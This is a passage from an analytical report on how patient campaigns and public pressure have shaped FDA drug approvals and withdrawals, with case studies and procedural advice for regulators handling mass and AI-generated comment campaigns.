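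Leaving out refusals can be just as misleading. When Carpenter, Feinstein and colleagues expanded their sample to include drugs the FDA had not approved, the estimated effect of company size on review time grew by more than 250%. Patient pressure might likewise matter more, or less, for drugs close to refusal, where a campaign is most likely to decide the outcome, than for drugs that were always going to be approved.

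Forrest and colleagues want researchers to ask whether drugs approved under outside influence gave patients a meaningful benefit. They also want studies to account for the clinical evidence behind each approval, which few have done. Without that, researchers can't distinguish a fast approval of a promising drug for a deadly disease from one that officials granted to stop complaints.

### Approvals just before a deadline

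Research on deadlines comes closest to linking timing with quality. The 1992 law and its successors give the FDA six months to review a priority drug. The deadline for standard drugs was originally 12 months and became 10 after 1997. The agency has to meet the deadline for nine drugs out of ten or risk losing some of its fee income.

In Harvard Magazine's *Prescription for Error?* (2008), Carpenter explains that missing any one deadline mainly hurts the agency's reputation. As the date approaches, patient groups, investors and financial analysts start to weigh in. In the waiting-cost model, the cost of delay jumps just before the deadline and drops afterward. We would therefore expect the regulator to approve many drugs in the last weeks, including some it would otherwise have studied for longer.

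Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2012), in *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion*, found that approvals piled up near the deadline. Among priority drugs still under review, the approval rate was eight times as high in the sixth month as in the fourth. By the eighth month it had fallen to about a twelfth of its peak. Before the law, approvals had been unusually slow in the sixth month. For standard drugs, the peak came in the twelfth month and moved to the tenth when the deadline did, which is strong evidence that the deadline caused the rush.

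The study then followed 337 drugs approved between 1993 and 2007. Compared with other drugs, those approved in the last two months before their deadline had 3.27 times the odds of later acquiring the FDA's most serious warning and 6.92 times the odds of being withdrawn for safety reasons. Allowing for chance, the first figure could be anywhere from about 1.2 to 8.7, and the second from about 1.5 to 32. The second range is so wide because few drugs were withdrawn.

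An earlier version of this research appeared in *The New England Journal of Medicine* in 2008, and some FDA officials disputed it. Nardinelli and colleagues published a response the same year. The 2012 study covers a longer period and adds several checks, but it is also observational and, as it acknowledges, cannot rule out every other explanation.

Drugs approved just before a deadline may cause more problems because they are harder to review, even if nobody rushes. Reviewers may approve the simple cases early and still be arguing about the risky ones as the deadline nears. Carpenter and colleagues tried to allow for this by comparing drugs of similar novelty and priority. They also compared the last-minute approvals with drugs that the FDA had approved after a similar length of review before there were deadlines. The last-minute approvals had more problems in both comparisons. If difficulty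 alone were the cause, the older drugs should have had as many. This makes rushing a more plausible cause, although reviewers may know things about a drug's difficulty that no database records.

The FDA may have been right to approve some of the drugs that later received warnings, even if their original labels did not inform doctors properly. Reviewers settle the wording of the label near the end of a review, and in a 2003 survey by government inspectors, FDA staff complained of having to rush it. A few more weeks might have produced a better label without changing the decision to approve. Rushed labels are a weaker explanation for drugs that were later withdrawn.

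Carpenter and colleagues also looked at reports of deaths among people taking drugs, and found that a safety withdrawal was associated with almost 30,000 additional reports. Doctors and companies report deaths that they only suspect a drug of causing, and fail to report many others, so this figure does not measure how many people the drugs killed. Carpenter and colleagues do not attribute any number of deaths to approvals made near a deadline, and they accept that the deadlines may have done more good than harm, since patients got many useful drugs sooner.

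Some people who had demanded faster approvals came to regret it. Carpenter and colleagues quote one AIDS activist who lamented that activists and regulators had together helped to "unleash drugs with well-documented toxicities onto the market" without rigorous evidence that they worked. This is one person's judgment, but the activist had supported the push for faster approvals and had no reason to discredit it.

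None of these studies directly measures the effect of a campaign. Every drug had a deadline, whether or not patients cared about the drug, and the researchers did not test whether the later problems were worse where patient groups had been active. The deadline studies show what can happen when the consequences of delay become much more serious on a known date. A company that announces when it expects a decision, as Tesla did with RDW, may create a similar date, but without the staff and legal rules that came with the FDA's deadlines.

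### Who speaks for patients

Patients also serve on the FDA's advisory committees. Besides scientists, a drug committee normally includes a consumer representative, who speaks for the general public, and a patient representative, who has the disease or cares for someone who does. Many such people belong to advocacy organizations, many of which take money from drug companies. One study estimated that 68% of patient organizations receive donations from the drug, device or biotechnology industries, and 12% reported getting more than half their funding from industry.

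*Prevalence of ties to industry-funded organizations among patient and consumer representatives* (Kanter and Mankowitz, 2026) examined 234 voting meetings held between 2013 and 2022. Kanter and Mankowitz looked up each representative's role in advocacy groups and each group's donors in the year of the meeting. At 38% of meetings, at least one representative was active in a group that drug companies funded. At 11%, or about 25 meetings, the group had received money from the company whose drug the committee was reviewing.

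These figures are probably too low, because the researchers assumed a group had no drug-company donors if they found none. The ties they counted were substantial, since they excluded people who had only donated to a group or attended an annual event, and about half of the affiliated patient representatives held a senior post such as founder or board member.

Graham and colleagues had earlier found a conflict involving a patient organization in only 9% of representatives' appearances between 2009 and 2012. Kanter and Mankowitz's 38% is the share of meetings where at least one representative had a tie, and a meeting usually has two representatives. Counted by appearance, their figure would be about 22%. That is still more than double the earlier one, perhaps because they searched more widely for affiliations.

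The representatives often did not disclose these ties at the meeting. Even when they named their organization, nobody had to tell the audience who funded it. Members must report financial relationships to the FDA, but the section for these is titled "Other Involvements" and takes up about 2% of the form. The FDA can let a member take part despite an apparent conflict, and it has never published the waivers it grants to allow this. The agency may therefore have known about some of the ties the researchers found, even though the public did not.

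People who ask to speak at a committee's public session are a separate group, which Kanter and Mankowitz did not count. Many of them also come from patient organizations, so the same question about funding applies.

A representative whose group received money from a company might have voted the same way without it, because someone with a serious disease has a strong reason of their own to want another treatment. Kanter and Mankowitz treat influence on votes as a separate question, which they did not try to answer. Answering it would require comparing the votes of representatives with and without ties on similar drugs, and the 25 or so meetings with money from the drug's own maker are too few for this. If representatives with such ties voted yes 80% of the time and others 70%, a researcher could not reliably distinguish the difference from chance with a sample of that size.

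Two studies in the 2026 review address the question more directly, but neither answers it. Tibau and colleagues found no significant link between committee members' financial conflicts and the votes at 82 meetings on cancer drugs. Their study covered the members' own conflicts, which are most common among the scientists, so it might not have counted a donation to a patient representative's organization.

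Zhang, Schwartz and Ross studied 376 meetings and found that the FDA was no more likely to depart from a committee's advice when public speakers had favored the product or the media had covered it. This is some evidence that speakers do not lead the FDA to reject its advisers' recommendations. But the study would not have detected an effect if testimony persuaded both the committee and the FDA, because the two would still have agreed.

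A patient representative's vote can decide the result only when the rest of the committee is almost evenly split. At least 60% of votes are not unanimous, but many of those are not close either. The FDA says that a member's main impact comes from the discussion, where a patient's account of living with the disease may influence several other votes. This influence is limited to drugs that go before a committee, which made up 59% of the new drugs the FDA approved in 2011 and 6% in 2021.

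## Drugs approved under patient pressure and what later trials found

Later trials of individual drugs can sometimes show whether patients gained from the drugs they campaigned for, which review times can't. Several of the best-known of these drugs reached patients through accelerated approval, a US route that AIDS activists helped create.

### How AIDS activists changed drug approval

According to Grossman's *The FDA and the Rise of the Empowered Patient in Twenty-First Century* (2015), patients played almost no part in the FDA's drug reviews as late as the 1970s. People with AIDS changed that in the 1980s through groups such as ACT UP, Project Inform and the Gay Men's Health Crisis. These groups began in the communities where people were dying of the disease, and no drug company had prompted them.

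In 1986, under pressure from these groups, the FDA let patients outside clinical trials take AZT. It approved the drug the next year without large late-stage trials, less than two years after the manufacturer had applied to test it in people. But in the main trial, 19 patients had died on placebo and only one on AZT. A later trial found that starting AZT before symptoms appeared did not help people live longer, so the benefit seen in very sick patients did not extend to everyone with the virus.

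Activists kept up the pressure because the FDA was still restricting other drugs. In autumn 1988, ACT UP staged a symbolic takeover of the agency's headquarters. Eight days later, the FDA issued a rule that let it approve drugs for life-threatening diseases after mid-stage trials. Officials could hardly have written the rule in eight days, so the protest may have sped up its release but was not the only cause.

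The next drug, ddI, is the clearest case of activists getting access without weakening the evidence. With help from federal officials, they persuaded the manufacturer to give ddI free to patients whom AZT had not helped and who did not qualify for the trials, so the trials lost few participants. In 1991 the FDA approved ddI before those trials had finished, relying on surrogate measures instead of survival. It made this approach a general rule in 1992, and Congress wrote an expanded version into law in 1997.

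HIV patients benefited greatly from the faster approval routes. From late 1995 the FDA approved a new class of HIV drugs very quickly, and US deaths from AIDS fell by nearly half between 1996 and 1997 as doctors combined these drugs with older ones. Nobody can say how many months sooner the drugs were approved because of the activists, but even a few months mattered to patients close to death.

### How accelerated approval works

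The FDA may grant accelerated approval to a drug for a serious disease if the drug affects a surrogate measure that is "reasonably likely to predict clinical benefit". The statute, U.S. Code's *Expedited Approval of Drugs For Serious Or Life-Threatening Diseases Or Conditions* (2023), also requires the agency to consider how severe and rare the disease is and whether other treatments exist. Patients' accounts of living with an untreatable disease are therefore relevant to what the agency must consider, but they do not show that the surrogate measure predicts clinical benefit.

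Some surrogate measures are well established. Doctors know from many trials that lowering LDL cholesterol lowers the risk of heart attacks, so the FDA accepts a reduction in LDL as a basis for ordinary approval. Accelerated approval relies on measures with less support. *Strengthening the FDA's Accelerated Approval Pathway* (Kaltenboeck, Ollendorf and Emond, 2026) explains that a measure must predict how the outcome changes when a drug changes the measure, and that correlation with the outcome is not enough.

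A surrogate measure can also miss a drug's harms. In 2008 the FDA granted accelerated approval to Avastin for advanced breast cancer because it delayed tumor growth. Four later trials failed to confirm that patients benefited. One reason they did not live longer was that more of them died from the treatment, which tumor scans could not have revealed.

The company is supposed to settle such doubts with a confirmatory trial after approval. In 2022 government inspectors found that 35 of the 104 drugs with unfinished trials had missed their original completion dates. Patients have little reason to risk getting a placebo in a trial once they can get the drug from their doctor. The lymphoma drug Folotyn received accelerated approval in 2009 before its confirmatory trials had begun, and its current trial is not due to finish until 2030.

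In late 2022, after the dispute over the Alzheimer's drug aducanumab, Congress gave the FDA the power to require that a confirmatory trial be underway before it approves a drug. RAPS's *FDA and industry support fixes to accelerated approval* quotes Jacqueline Corrigan-Curay, a senior FDA official, as saying that previously, if a drug met all the other criteria, "we couldn't say no". The agency must also set the terms of any required trial by the day it approves the drug, and companies must report their progress every 180 days instead of once a year.

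The reform also created a faster procedure for withdrawing approval. The FDA can use it if the company neglects the trial, if the trial fails to confirm the benefit, if other evidence leaves the drug's safety or effectiveness unproven, or if the company promotes the drug misleadingly. The law does not require withdrawal in these cases, so officials who fear patients' anger can still leave the drug on sale.

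### How many cancer approvals were confirmed

Some drugs will fail their confirmatory trials even when officials use accelerated approval sensibly. Tibau, Scheffer Cliff and colleagues (2025), in *Predictors of withdrawal of anticancer drug indications granted accelerated approval*, followed 167 uses of cancer drugs that the FDA had given accelerated approval between 1992 and 2022. By August 2024, the agency had converted 102 (61%) to regular approval, 31 (19%) had been withdrawn, and 34 (20%) were still awaiting an outcome. Withdrawals made up 23% of the 133 with an outcome.

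Conversion to regular approval is a generous measure of success, because companies often use surrogate measures in the confirmatory trial too. In *Costs and benefits of early access to new cancer drugs*, Naci, Shahzad and colleagues (2025) instead examined whether patients lived longer. They estimated that 178,708 people on Medicare, the US insurance program for older people, got early access to cancer drugs through accelerated approvals for 90 uses. Only 45% got a drug for a use that trials had shown to extend life, while 17% got one for a use that was later withdrawn.

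Early access still gave these patients an estimated 76,164 additional years of life, an average of about five months each. Three approvals, for melanoma and lung cancer, accounted for 68% of the gain. The estimate is approximate because it extrapolates from survival in trials and ignores quality of life. But it suggests that a few excellent drugs can justify an approval route that also admits many weak ones, and that a regulator who approved only drugs certain to work would have delayed some of the best.

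Neither study recorded whether patients had campaigned, but they provide a baseline. If about a quarter of accelerated cancer approvals with a known outcome end in withdrawal, one failed drug with a vocal patient group does not prove that the group caused the mistaken approval.

### The Duchenne drugs

Duchenne muscular dystrophy destroys boys' muscles because their bodies make almost none of a protein called dystrophin. Sarepta's drug eteplirsen was meant to help their bodies make a shortened version. In the trials, the boys' dystrophin stayed below 1% of the normal level. Key FDA staff thought a benefit would be reasonably likely only at 10% or more. The boys also showed no improvement in how far they could walk in six minutes.

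Families affected by Duchenne muscular dystrophy campaigned hard for approval of Sarepta's drug eteplirsen. They wanted a treatment for their children, but some Duchenne groups also had funding ties to drugmakers including Sarepta, BioPharma Dive later reported. An advisory committee voted against the drug in 2016, but the head of the FDA's drug center overruled her scientific reviewers and approved it. She had raised the concern that a rejection could threaten the company's finances, according to Forrest and colleagues. Sarepta still sells eteplirsen but did not produce confirmatory results by the deadline. In November 2025 it published trials of two similar drugs, which did not significantly improve boys' ability to climb stairs over 96 weeks.

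Sarepta's gene therapy Elevidys received accelerated approval in 2023. In its confirmatory trial, treated boys improved by 2.6 points on a 34-point scale of movement and boys on placebo by 1.9, a difference that could be due to chance. Treated boys did better on some secondary measures, including how quickly they could stand up. Parents and advocates argued that these changes mattered to them. The FDA accepted the argument, granted full approval for boys who could walk, and extended accelerated approval to those who could not.

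Kaltenboeck and colleagues point out that researchers had not designed the trial to draw conclusions from secondary measures such as standing up unaided. Parents can judge better than anyone how much such an improvement would matter to their son, and they testified that it would, but the doubt was about whether the drug had caused one.

In July 2025, after three deaths linked to Sarepta's gene therapies, the FDA asked the company to stop shipping Elevidys. Sarepta initially refused, then agreed. Bloomberg Law's *FDA's Prasad Exits Following Political Backlash Over Sarepta* (2025) reported that parents demanded access and conservative commentators attacked Vinay Prasad, the official responsible. On 28 July the agency recommended resuming shipments for boys who could walk. Prasad left the FDA within days and returned less than two weeks later.

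According to AABB's *Sarepta Resumes Select Gene Therapy Shipments Following FDA Recommendation* (2025), the official reason for resuming shipments was that investigators had found the death of an eight-year-old in Brazil unrelated to the treatment. That cannot be the whole explanation, because the FDA had asked for the halt a week before the formal investigation of that death, which The Medicine Maker's *What Happened with Sarepta, Elevidys and Vinay Prasad* dates to 25 July. The finding did not address the earlier deaths that had prompted the request.

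The consumer group Public Citizen, which had opposed the drug's approval, wrote that the FDA "caved" to public pressure. The agency said it had listened to the "important voice" of Duchenne patients. An investment analyst quoted by BioPharma Dive attributed the reversal to patient advocacy and a rebuke from senior figures in the Trump administration. Pressure therefore probably affected the timing, but outsiders cannot tell how much of that effect was due to parents and how much to politicians.

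In November 2025 the FDA added its most serious warning to Elevidys and limited the drug to patients aged four and older who can walk, because the fatal liver failures had occurred in patients who could not. This decision fits the medical evidence better than the earlier total halt or giving in completely to patients. Fidler (2026) reports in *Sarepta, in search of a turnaround, taps ex-AbbVie exec Severino as CEO* that the drug was still on sale in July 2026, when sales were falling and Sarepta appointed a new chief executive.

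### Aducanumab and flibanserin

Biogen's aducanumab clears amyloid plaques, deposits in the brain that many researchers believe help cause Alzheimer's disease. The company had stopped its two main trials early because they seemed likely to fail, but a later analysis found slower mental decline at the high dose in one of them. The Alzheimer's Association, which received money from Biogen and other drugmakers, publicly urged approval, but the FDA's advisers opposed it.

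In June 2021 the FDA granted accelerated approval to Biogen's Alzheimer's drug aducanumab because it removed amyloid plaques. This was an odd use of a surrogate measure, since the agency already had trial results on the outcome that mattered and had found them insufficient for ordinary approval. Three FDA advisers resigned. A congressional inquiry called the review "atypical" and criticized inappropriate collaboration between the agency and Biogen. The inquiry therefore documented the company's private access to officials, a source of influence that would have existed even without patient pressure.

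Few patients received aducanumab after it was approved. Medicare limited coverage because it was unsure that removing plaques helped people, and *A review of public comments* on that decision found that most commenters also thought evidence of a benefit was lacking. The public was less united than the campaign for approval had suggested. Biogen gave up the drug in 2024 and ended its confirmatory trial of about 1,000 participants before the trial could show whether the drug worked. Two other plaque-clearing drugs have since slowed decline in trials. Those results make the FDA's theory look less unreasonable than it did in 2021, but they do not show that aducanumab worked.

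The campaign for flibanserin, a pill for low sexual desire in women, was the most openly commercial. After the FDA rejected the drug in 2010 and 2013, its maker, Sprout Pharmaceuticals, helped fund Even the Score, a coalition that accused the agency of sexism for approving drugs for men's sexual problems and none for women's. The charge raised a fair question about how officials weigh women's complaints, but the number of drugs approved for each sex was not evidence of whether flibanserin worked. In trials, women taking it averaged between half and one more satisfying sexual experience a month than women on placebo, and some fainted or developed low blood pressure, especially when they drank alcohol.

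The FDA approved flibanserin in August 2015 with its strongest warning and restrictions on who could prescribe it. Its maker, Sprout, had submitted new safety studies since the last rejection, so the campaign was not the only thing that had changed. A larger company bought Sprout within days for about $1 billion, but few women took the drug. The FDA relaxed the alcohol warning in 2019 after further studies. The approval was an ordinary one that did not depend on later trials confirming a surrogate measure, and no later trial overturned it. Critics objected in 2015 that the benefit was too small, which is a judgment about values as much as evidence.

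### Two ALS drugs with different results

Amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS) gradually paralyzes people and usually kills them within a few years. Patients campaigned for two experimental treatments at about the same time, and regulators approved only one.

The largest ALS charities supported Relyvrio, an ALS drug from Amylyx. One of them, the ALS Association, helped pay for its development with donations from the Ice Bucket Challenge. In a trial of 137 people, patients on the drug lost physical function more slowly over 24 weeks. FDA advisers narrowly opposed approval in March 2022 but favored it at a second meeting in September, after Amylyx presented more analysis and said it would withdraw the drug if a larger trial failed. The FDA approved Relyvrio that month. In March 2024 the larger trial, with 664 people, found no benefit, and Amylyx announced the withdrawal within weeks.

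Supporters also campaigned hard for NurOwn, a stem-cell treatment from BrainStorm. Tens of thousands of people signed petitions, and patients who believed it had helped them spoke to officials and members of Congress. But NurOwn had failed its main trial of about 190 people. A third of treated patients met the target for slower decline, compared with 28% on placebo, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The FDA refused to accept the application in 2022. BrainStorm insisted on a hearing, and in September 2023 the FDA's advisers voted 17 to 1 against the treatment. The company then withdrew its application.

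Relyvrio and NurOwn were both ALS treatments, and many of the same people campaigned for them, so the comparison holds a good deal constant. The simplest explanation for the different decisions is that Relyvrio had a small positive trial and NurOwn had a larger negative one. Pressure may still have helped Relyvrio, because a campaign may be able to influence a decision when the evidence is uncertain, even if it can't win approval for a treatment that clearly failed its trial.

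### Elamipretide

Elamipretide fits that rule less neatly, because it won approval despite missing its main trial goals. It treats Barth syndrome, a genetic disease that weakens the heart and muscles and affects about 150 people in the United States. The Barth Syndrome Foundation approached the drug's maker, Stealth BioTherapeutics, in 2014 and suggested that it study the disease, according to BioSpace's *Stealth, Barth Community Await FDA Verdict With Everything at Stake*. Patients then came to depend on the company's survival. The foundation's chair, Kate McCurdy, who had lost a son to the disease, expected Stealth to go out of business without an approval.

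The FDA's *Drug Trials Snapshots Forzinity* describes a trial of Forzinity in only 12 patients. They did not walk significantly farther after 12 weeks on the drug than after 12 weeks on placebo. Later, when all of them knew they were taking the drug, their knee muscle strength rose by about 45%. FDA reviewers warned that patients who know they are taking a drug may try harder on the walking test, and a test of knee strength also depends on effort.

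Advisers voted 10 to 6 for approval in October 2024. The FDA rejected the drug in May 2025 but suggested knee strength as a possible basis for accelerated approval. It had earlier considered that measure invalid, according to pharmaphorum's *Stealth's patience rewarded as FDA approves Barth drug*. Stealth resubmitted its application on 15 August. The foundation expected another six-month review and announced an "Elamipretide Action Week" for 18 to 22 August. On its page *Make a Meeting Thursday*, it gave supporters a letter template, asked them to meet their members of Congress and warned that patients could lose access as soon as September.

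Within a week of the resubmission, the FDA set a target date of 26 September. It approved the drug on 19 September, 35 days after receiving the new application. BioCentury's *FDA grants long-awaited approval to Stealth's Barth therapy* (2025) reported that Stealth's years of effort had also included a face-to-face meeting with the FDA's commissioner. The FDA had offered the accelerated route in May, so the August campaign cannot explain that offer, but it may well have helped to shorten the review. Officials had already spent 16 months on largely the same data, so a quick second review was not necessarily careless.

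The approval of elamipretide covers people weighing at least 30 kg, about half of those with the disease. As a condition, the FDA required a randomized, placebo-controlled trial to find out whether stronger knees lead to a real benefit. The trial was recruiting in May 2026, according to the ISRCTN registry (2026). Until the results are out, we can't tell whether patient pressure saved a useful drug or got one wrongly approved.

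### Did pressure cause bad approvals?

People who think patient pressure leads the FDA to approve ineffective drugs usually cite eteplirsen, aducanumab and Relyvrio. These examples are less persuasive than they look, because writers choose cases that went badly. Suppose the FDA grants 100 accelerated approvals, 20 of them after large campaigns, and a quarter of the drugs in each group fail. A critic can fill an article with the five campaign drugs that failed. The article will leave out the 15 campaign drugs that worked and the 20 failures that had no campaign, so readers cannot see that the failure rates were equal.

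A failed trial is also weak evidence about whether approval was reasonable at the time. Suppose a drug for a fatal disease has a 60% chance of working, and its confirmatory trial will detect a real benefit 80% of the time and wrongly find one in a useless drug 2.5% of the time. The trial then has a 51% chance of failing (0.6 × 0.2 + 0.4 × 0.975). An agency that approved many such drugs would see about half of them fail, though patients with no other treatment might think every one was worth trying. After a failed trial, the drug would still have about a 24% chance of working (0.12 ÷ 0.51).

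This defense is strong for Relyvrio, because the FDA had a positive trial, a larger one was already running, and the company kept its promise to withdraw the drug if the larger trial failed. It is weak for eteplirsen, since the agency's own reviewers considered the evidence inadequate before the decision. The later results are mainly useful for checking how well officials estimated the chances that each drug worked.

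Even a decision that the evidence did not support may have had causes other than patient pressure. The official who approved eteplirsen worried about the manufacturer's finances, and Biogen worked unusually closely with the staff reviewing aducanumab. If the FDA would have made the same choices for those reasons without patient pressure, the campaigns did not distort them. Officials may also give reasons that sound better than their real ones, so their explanations do not prove what drove the decisions. Forrest and colleagues add that the FDA has no explicit criteria for decisions like these, which makes undue influence hard to distinguish from legitimate judgment.

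Mass support has sometimes failed to win FDA approval. In a 1977 poll, 58% of Americans wanted Laetrile, a supposed cancer cure made from apricot pits, to be legal, and half the states eventually legalized it. The FDA never approved it, and a later trial found no benefit. Together with the NurOwn case, this makes it hard to argue that the agency simply gives in to the loudest advocates.

The FDA approved eteplirsen and aducanumab against its advisers' recommendations, and it accepted results on secondary measures for Elevidys after the drug had failed on the main one. Patients had the most to gain when, as in these cases, the evidence was open to interpretation and a senior official could choose the more hopeful reading.

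### Why it is hard to take a product away

When a confirmatory trial fails, patients hear that they must give up a drug they may believe is keeping them alive. Some will have improved while taking it, but they cannot know whether the drug was responsible. Approval has also given the company sales to protect.

In 1977 the FDA proposed to ban saccharin, then the only artificial sweetener on the US market, because it caused cancer in rats and the law left the agency no choice. Diabetics and millions of people who drank diet soda protested, and a survey found 76% against the ban and 15% for it. Congress responded that year by passing a law that suspended the ban and required a warning instead.

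Companies have contested the FDA's proposal to withdraw an accelerated approval only three times. The FDA took 11 months to remove Avastin's approval for breast cancer and 30 months to remove Makena, a drug meant to prevent premature birth. Makena's maker had helped fund an alliance of advocacy groups that opposed the withdrawal. Removing Makena took more than four times as long as the FDA's original 207-day review, according to AgencyIQ's *Accelerated Removal*. Removing the third drug, Pepaxto, took seven months under the faster procedure of 2022, but the FDA's head of cancer drugs still called the process "arduous", according to Pink Sheet's *US FDA Has History Of Pushing Sponsors On Confirmatory Trials … Sometimes*.

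Most companies comply when the FDA asks them to withdraw an approval, so the contested cases alone give too negative a picture. Kaltenboeck and colleagues count 25 withdrawals of accelerated approvals for cancer uses since 2021, compared with six between 1999 and 2021. They also cite an analysis in which the average time to withdrawal fell from 9.5 years for approvals before 2014 to 3.2 years for later ones. Part of that fall arises because later approvals have had less time to be withdrawn, and one granted in 2020 cannot yet have lasted nine years. Many of these drugs had substitutes or stayed on sale for other cancers, so patients lost less than a Duchenne family would if its drug were withdrawn.

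Starting the confirmatory trial before approval helps patients learn sooner whether a drug works. Among the withdrawn cancer uses that Tibau and colleagues studied, the median time to withdrawal was 3.8 years if the confirmatory trial had begun by approval and 7.3 years if it had not. The early start may not account for the whole difference, because companies with promising drugs may also start trials earlier. Relyvrio still shows the advantage, since its larger trial was already running when the FDA approved it and patients had an answer 18 months later.

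Elevidys shows a limit of the 2022 reform, whose faster withdrawal procedure applies only to accelerated approvals. By July 2025 the FDA had given Elevidys full approval for boys who could walk, so a contested withdrawal for them would have had to follow the slower ordinary process. The agency instead asked for an immediate halt, and Kaltenboeck and colleagues think the abruptness made the backlash worse. Because Elevidys is a single infusion, the boys who stood to lose from a halt were mostly those still waiting for a treatment that the approval had made available to them.

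## Handling a campaign while a decision is pending

Regulators find it hard to take a product away from people who already use it, so the best time to deal with user pressure is before approval. Officials can borrow much of the method from guidance on mass comments. The Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS), a federal agency that advises other agencies on procedure, recommends in *Managing Mass, Computer-Generated, and Falsely Attributed Comments* (2021) that agencies use technology to process large mailings efficiently while keeping the process clear to commenters. ACUS wants agencies to "welcome" campaigns that file one comment over many signatures, according to Next TV's *FCC Gets Federal Direction on Handling Bogus, Mass Comments*. ACUS also encourages agencies to say which kinds of comments would help most, according to The Regulatory Review's *Improving the Management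 of Public Comments in a Digital Age* (2021).

Later guidance takes a similar approach. In *Modernizing the Regulatory Comment Process*, Revesz (2024) described software that had reduced 300,000 comments on one proposed rule to 30,000 distinct ones. A U.S. House of Representatives bill, the *Comment Integrity and Management Act* (2026), would require agencies to label mass comments and allow them to publish one sample with a count of the rest. In *Stakeholder consultation* (2023), part of a manual for policy staff, the European Commission tells staff to analyze campaign responses separately from all others.

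SB 1159, the California bill on AI-generated feedback, became law in September, according to GovBuddy's *SB 1159* (2026). The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1159* (2026) reports that two civil-liberties groups objected that the bill created barriers to participation while doing little about fraud. The committee proposed amendments to protect people who use AI to write their own comments and to outlaw false claims that a real person had taken part.

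Most of this guidance concerns rules and policy proposals. The House bill, for instance, does not cover emails about one company's application. An authority that approves products has to adapt the guidance and add some steps, starting before any campaign begins.

### Before the emails arrive

The authority should publish its criteria and timetable before companies apply. The criteria should state which tests a product must pass, how much weight the authority gives to harm to outsiders, and what information from users would be useful. The timetable should list the events that can change a date, such as a failed test or late data.

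An authority could instead settle the criteria with each applicant during the review. This flexibility helps when nobody yet knows how a new technology will fail, but every later change to the criteria then looks like a concession and may be one. The FDA's accelerated approval has this weakness because neither the agency nor federal law defines when a surrogate measure is "reasonably likely" to predict a benefit, as Policy & Medicine's *HHS OIG Reviews FDA's Accelerated Approval of Aducanumab* (2025) points out. If a criterion first appears in the decision, the authority did not settle it before deciding.

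Staff should also log every contact with the applicant, including what it asked for and what staff agreed to. According to House Oversight Committee Democrats' *Maloney and Pallone Release Staff Report on Review, Approval, and Pricing* (2022), FDA staff and Biogen had at least 115 meetings, calls and substantive email exchanges about aducanumab in 12 months. Investigators found another 66 calls and exchanges that nobody had recorded. The FDA could not give the total number of meetings because it lacked a "clear record".

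Logging all 181 contacts at five minutes each would have taken about 15 hours. Recording only formal meetings takes less time and lets engineers talk more freely, but it leaves out the informal calls in which a company may ask for an easier test. An outsider can check the log by asking the company for its own list of contacts and comparing the two.

### When the emails arrive

A clerk with no part in the assessment should receive the campaign's messages in a separate mailbox. If technical assessors read the mail themselves, they might spot an important fault report sooner, but they would spend days on it and learn how many people want the system approved.

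Whoever makes the final decision needs the same protection. At the South Coast air district, staff wrote the rules on gas appliances and a separate board of 13 voted on them, so shielding only the staff would have left the board exposed. Elected board members may reasonably want to hear from constituents, but they should be careful about replying. Takemura reports that two county commissioners answered emails from apparent constituents and learned that those people had never sent them. The separation has failed if assessors' notes mention the volume of mail or a director quotes a letter that no clerk passed on.

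The authority should then ask the company, and any group that organized messages for it, to hand over the prompts they sent and disclose how they chose the recipients and who paid. Staff should immediately save any campaign material they find online, because the European Commission warns that it often changes or disappears after a consultation closes. An authority without the power to demand answers can publish its questions and name the organizations that did not reply. It should still check any factual claims in messages from those organizations' supporters.

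Leaving these questions until after the decision saves work if nobody challenges the decision. But in February 2026, eight months after the South Coast vote, advocates were still asking prosecutors to find out who had funded the campaign, according to the Sierra Club's *Advocates Call on CA Attorney General, LA District Attorney to Investigate AI* (2026). The Sierra Club had supported the rules, so it had an interest in discrediting the opposition, but nobody else knew who the funder was either. The district told Planning Magazine that such paid campaigns can be difficult to verify. If a funder first appears in lobbying records after the decision, that suggests the authority asked too little or somebody gave it a false answer.

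The European Commission suggests judging the credibility of organizations that support the applicant by their age, expertise, representativeness, track record and reputation. Expertise and representativeness matter in an approval, but age and reputation would count against a newly formed group of patients or cyclists, whose complaint may be as sound as an established group's.

### Summarizing the new facts once

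After grouping nearly identical emails, staff should write one summary of the facts not already in the file. It should give the number of people who independently reported each fact, but leave out the praise and the total number of emails. Staff can pass urgent faults straight to the testers instead of sending the director daily updates. Daily updates would also reveal these faults sooner than a single summary, but they would constantly remind the director of the campaign.

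Software can reduce the time it takes to read responses. According to the UK government's *Ground-breaking use of AI saves taxpayers’ money and delivers greater government efficiency*, an AI tool called Consult sorted more than 50,000 responses about the water industry by theme in about two hours for £240. Experts then spent 22 hours checking the results. The tool agreed with at least one of two groups of human reviewers almost 83% of the time, while the groups agreed with each other 55% of the time. That comparison favors the tool because it could match either group. On a measure of agreement that compared it with each group separately, the tool scored 0.79 and 0.82, while the two groups scored 0.74 with each other.

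Sorting letters by theme is different from finding one unreported fault among thousands of them. Some US agencies use AI to classify comments by position, which is even less helpful to an approval because it discards the facts the regulator needs. Lee (2026), in *AI Push in Rulemaking Adds New Legal Risks for Federal Agencies*, reported that the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention uses AI to judge whether each commenter supports, opposes or is neutral about a proposed rule.

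A single summary also gives its writer a lot of power. An article in the Yale Journal on Regulation quotes a federal appeals court's warning that relying on "severely skewed staff summaries" may breach an agency's duty to consider comments on a rule. A second person should therefore compare the summary with a sample of the original messages, and the decision-maker should be able to look up any message it covers. The worst sign of failure would be an accident caused by a fault that users had described in messages nobody read.

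### Deciding and publishing what counted

Assessors should sign and date a draft recommendation before they see the summary, then write a second version and explain every difference. A reviewer can compare the two drafts to see what the new facts changed, and compare the second draft with the final decision to see whether anything else changed the recommendation. Assessors may become attached to their first draft, and it could leak, but without it a reviewer has to rely on the assessors' memories of their earlier views.

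The authority should then decide on the published date unless one of the listed events has moved it. Waiting for the campaign to die down makes people who would benefit from the product wait longer. Deciding early to stop the emails gives the company what it asked for. In either case, the authority has changed the date without a reason in the file.

In its published decision, the authority should list each new fact from users, the test it led to and any resulting change. It should also give the number of messages and say that the number carried no weight. The European Commission similarly requires officials to explain why they did not follow widely supported views. Publishing only the result can save time, but others will then give their own account of what the campaign achieved. After the South Coast vote, the consultant behind the emails claimed the credit, while the district's spokeswoman,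 according to Government Technology, could not comment on whether the emails had influenced the board.

### Conditions that hold under later pressure

A conditional approval depends on limits, monitoring or further evidence, and the authority can withdraw it if these conditions are not met. The authority should write the conditions to leave as little as possible open to dispute, because officials may later face a campaign against withdrawal.

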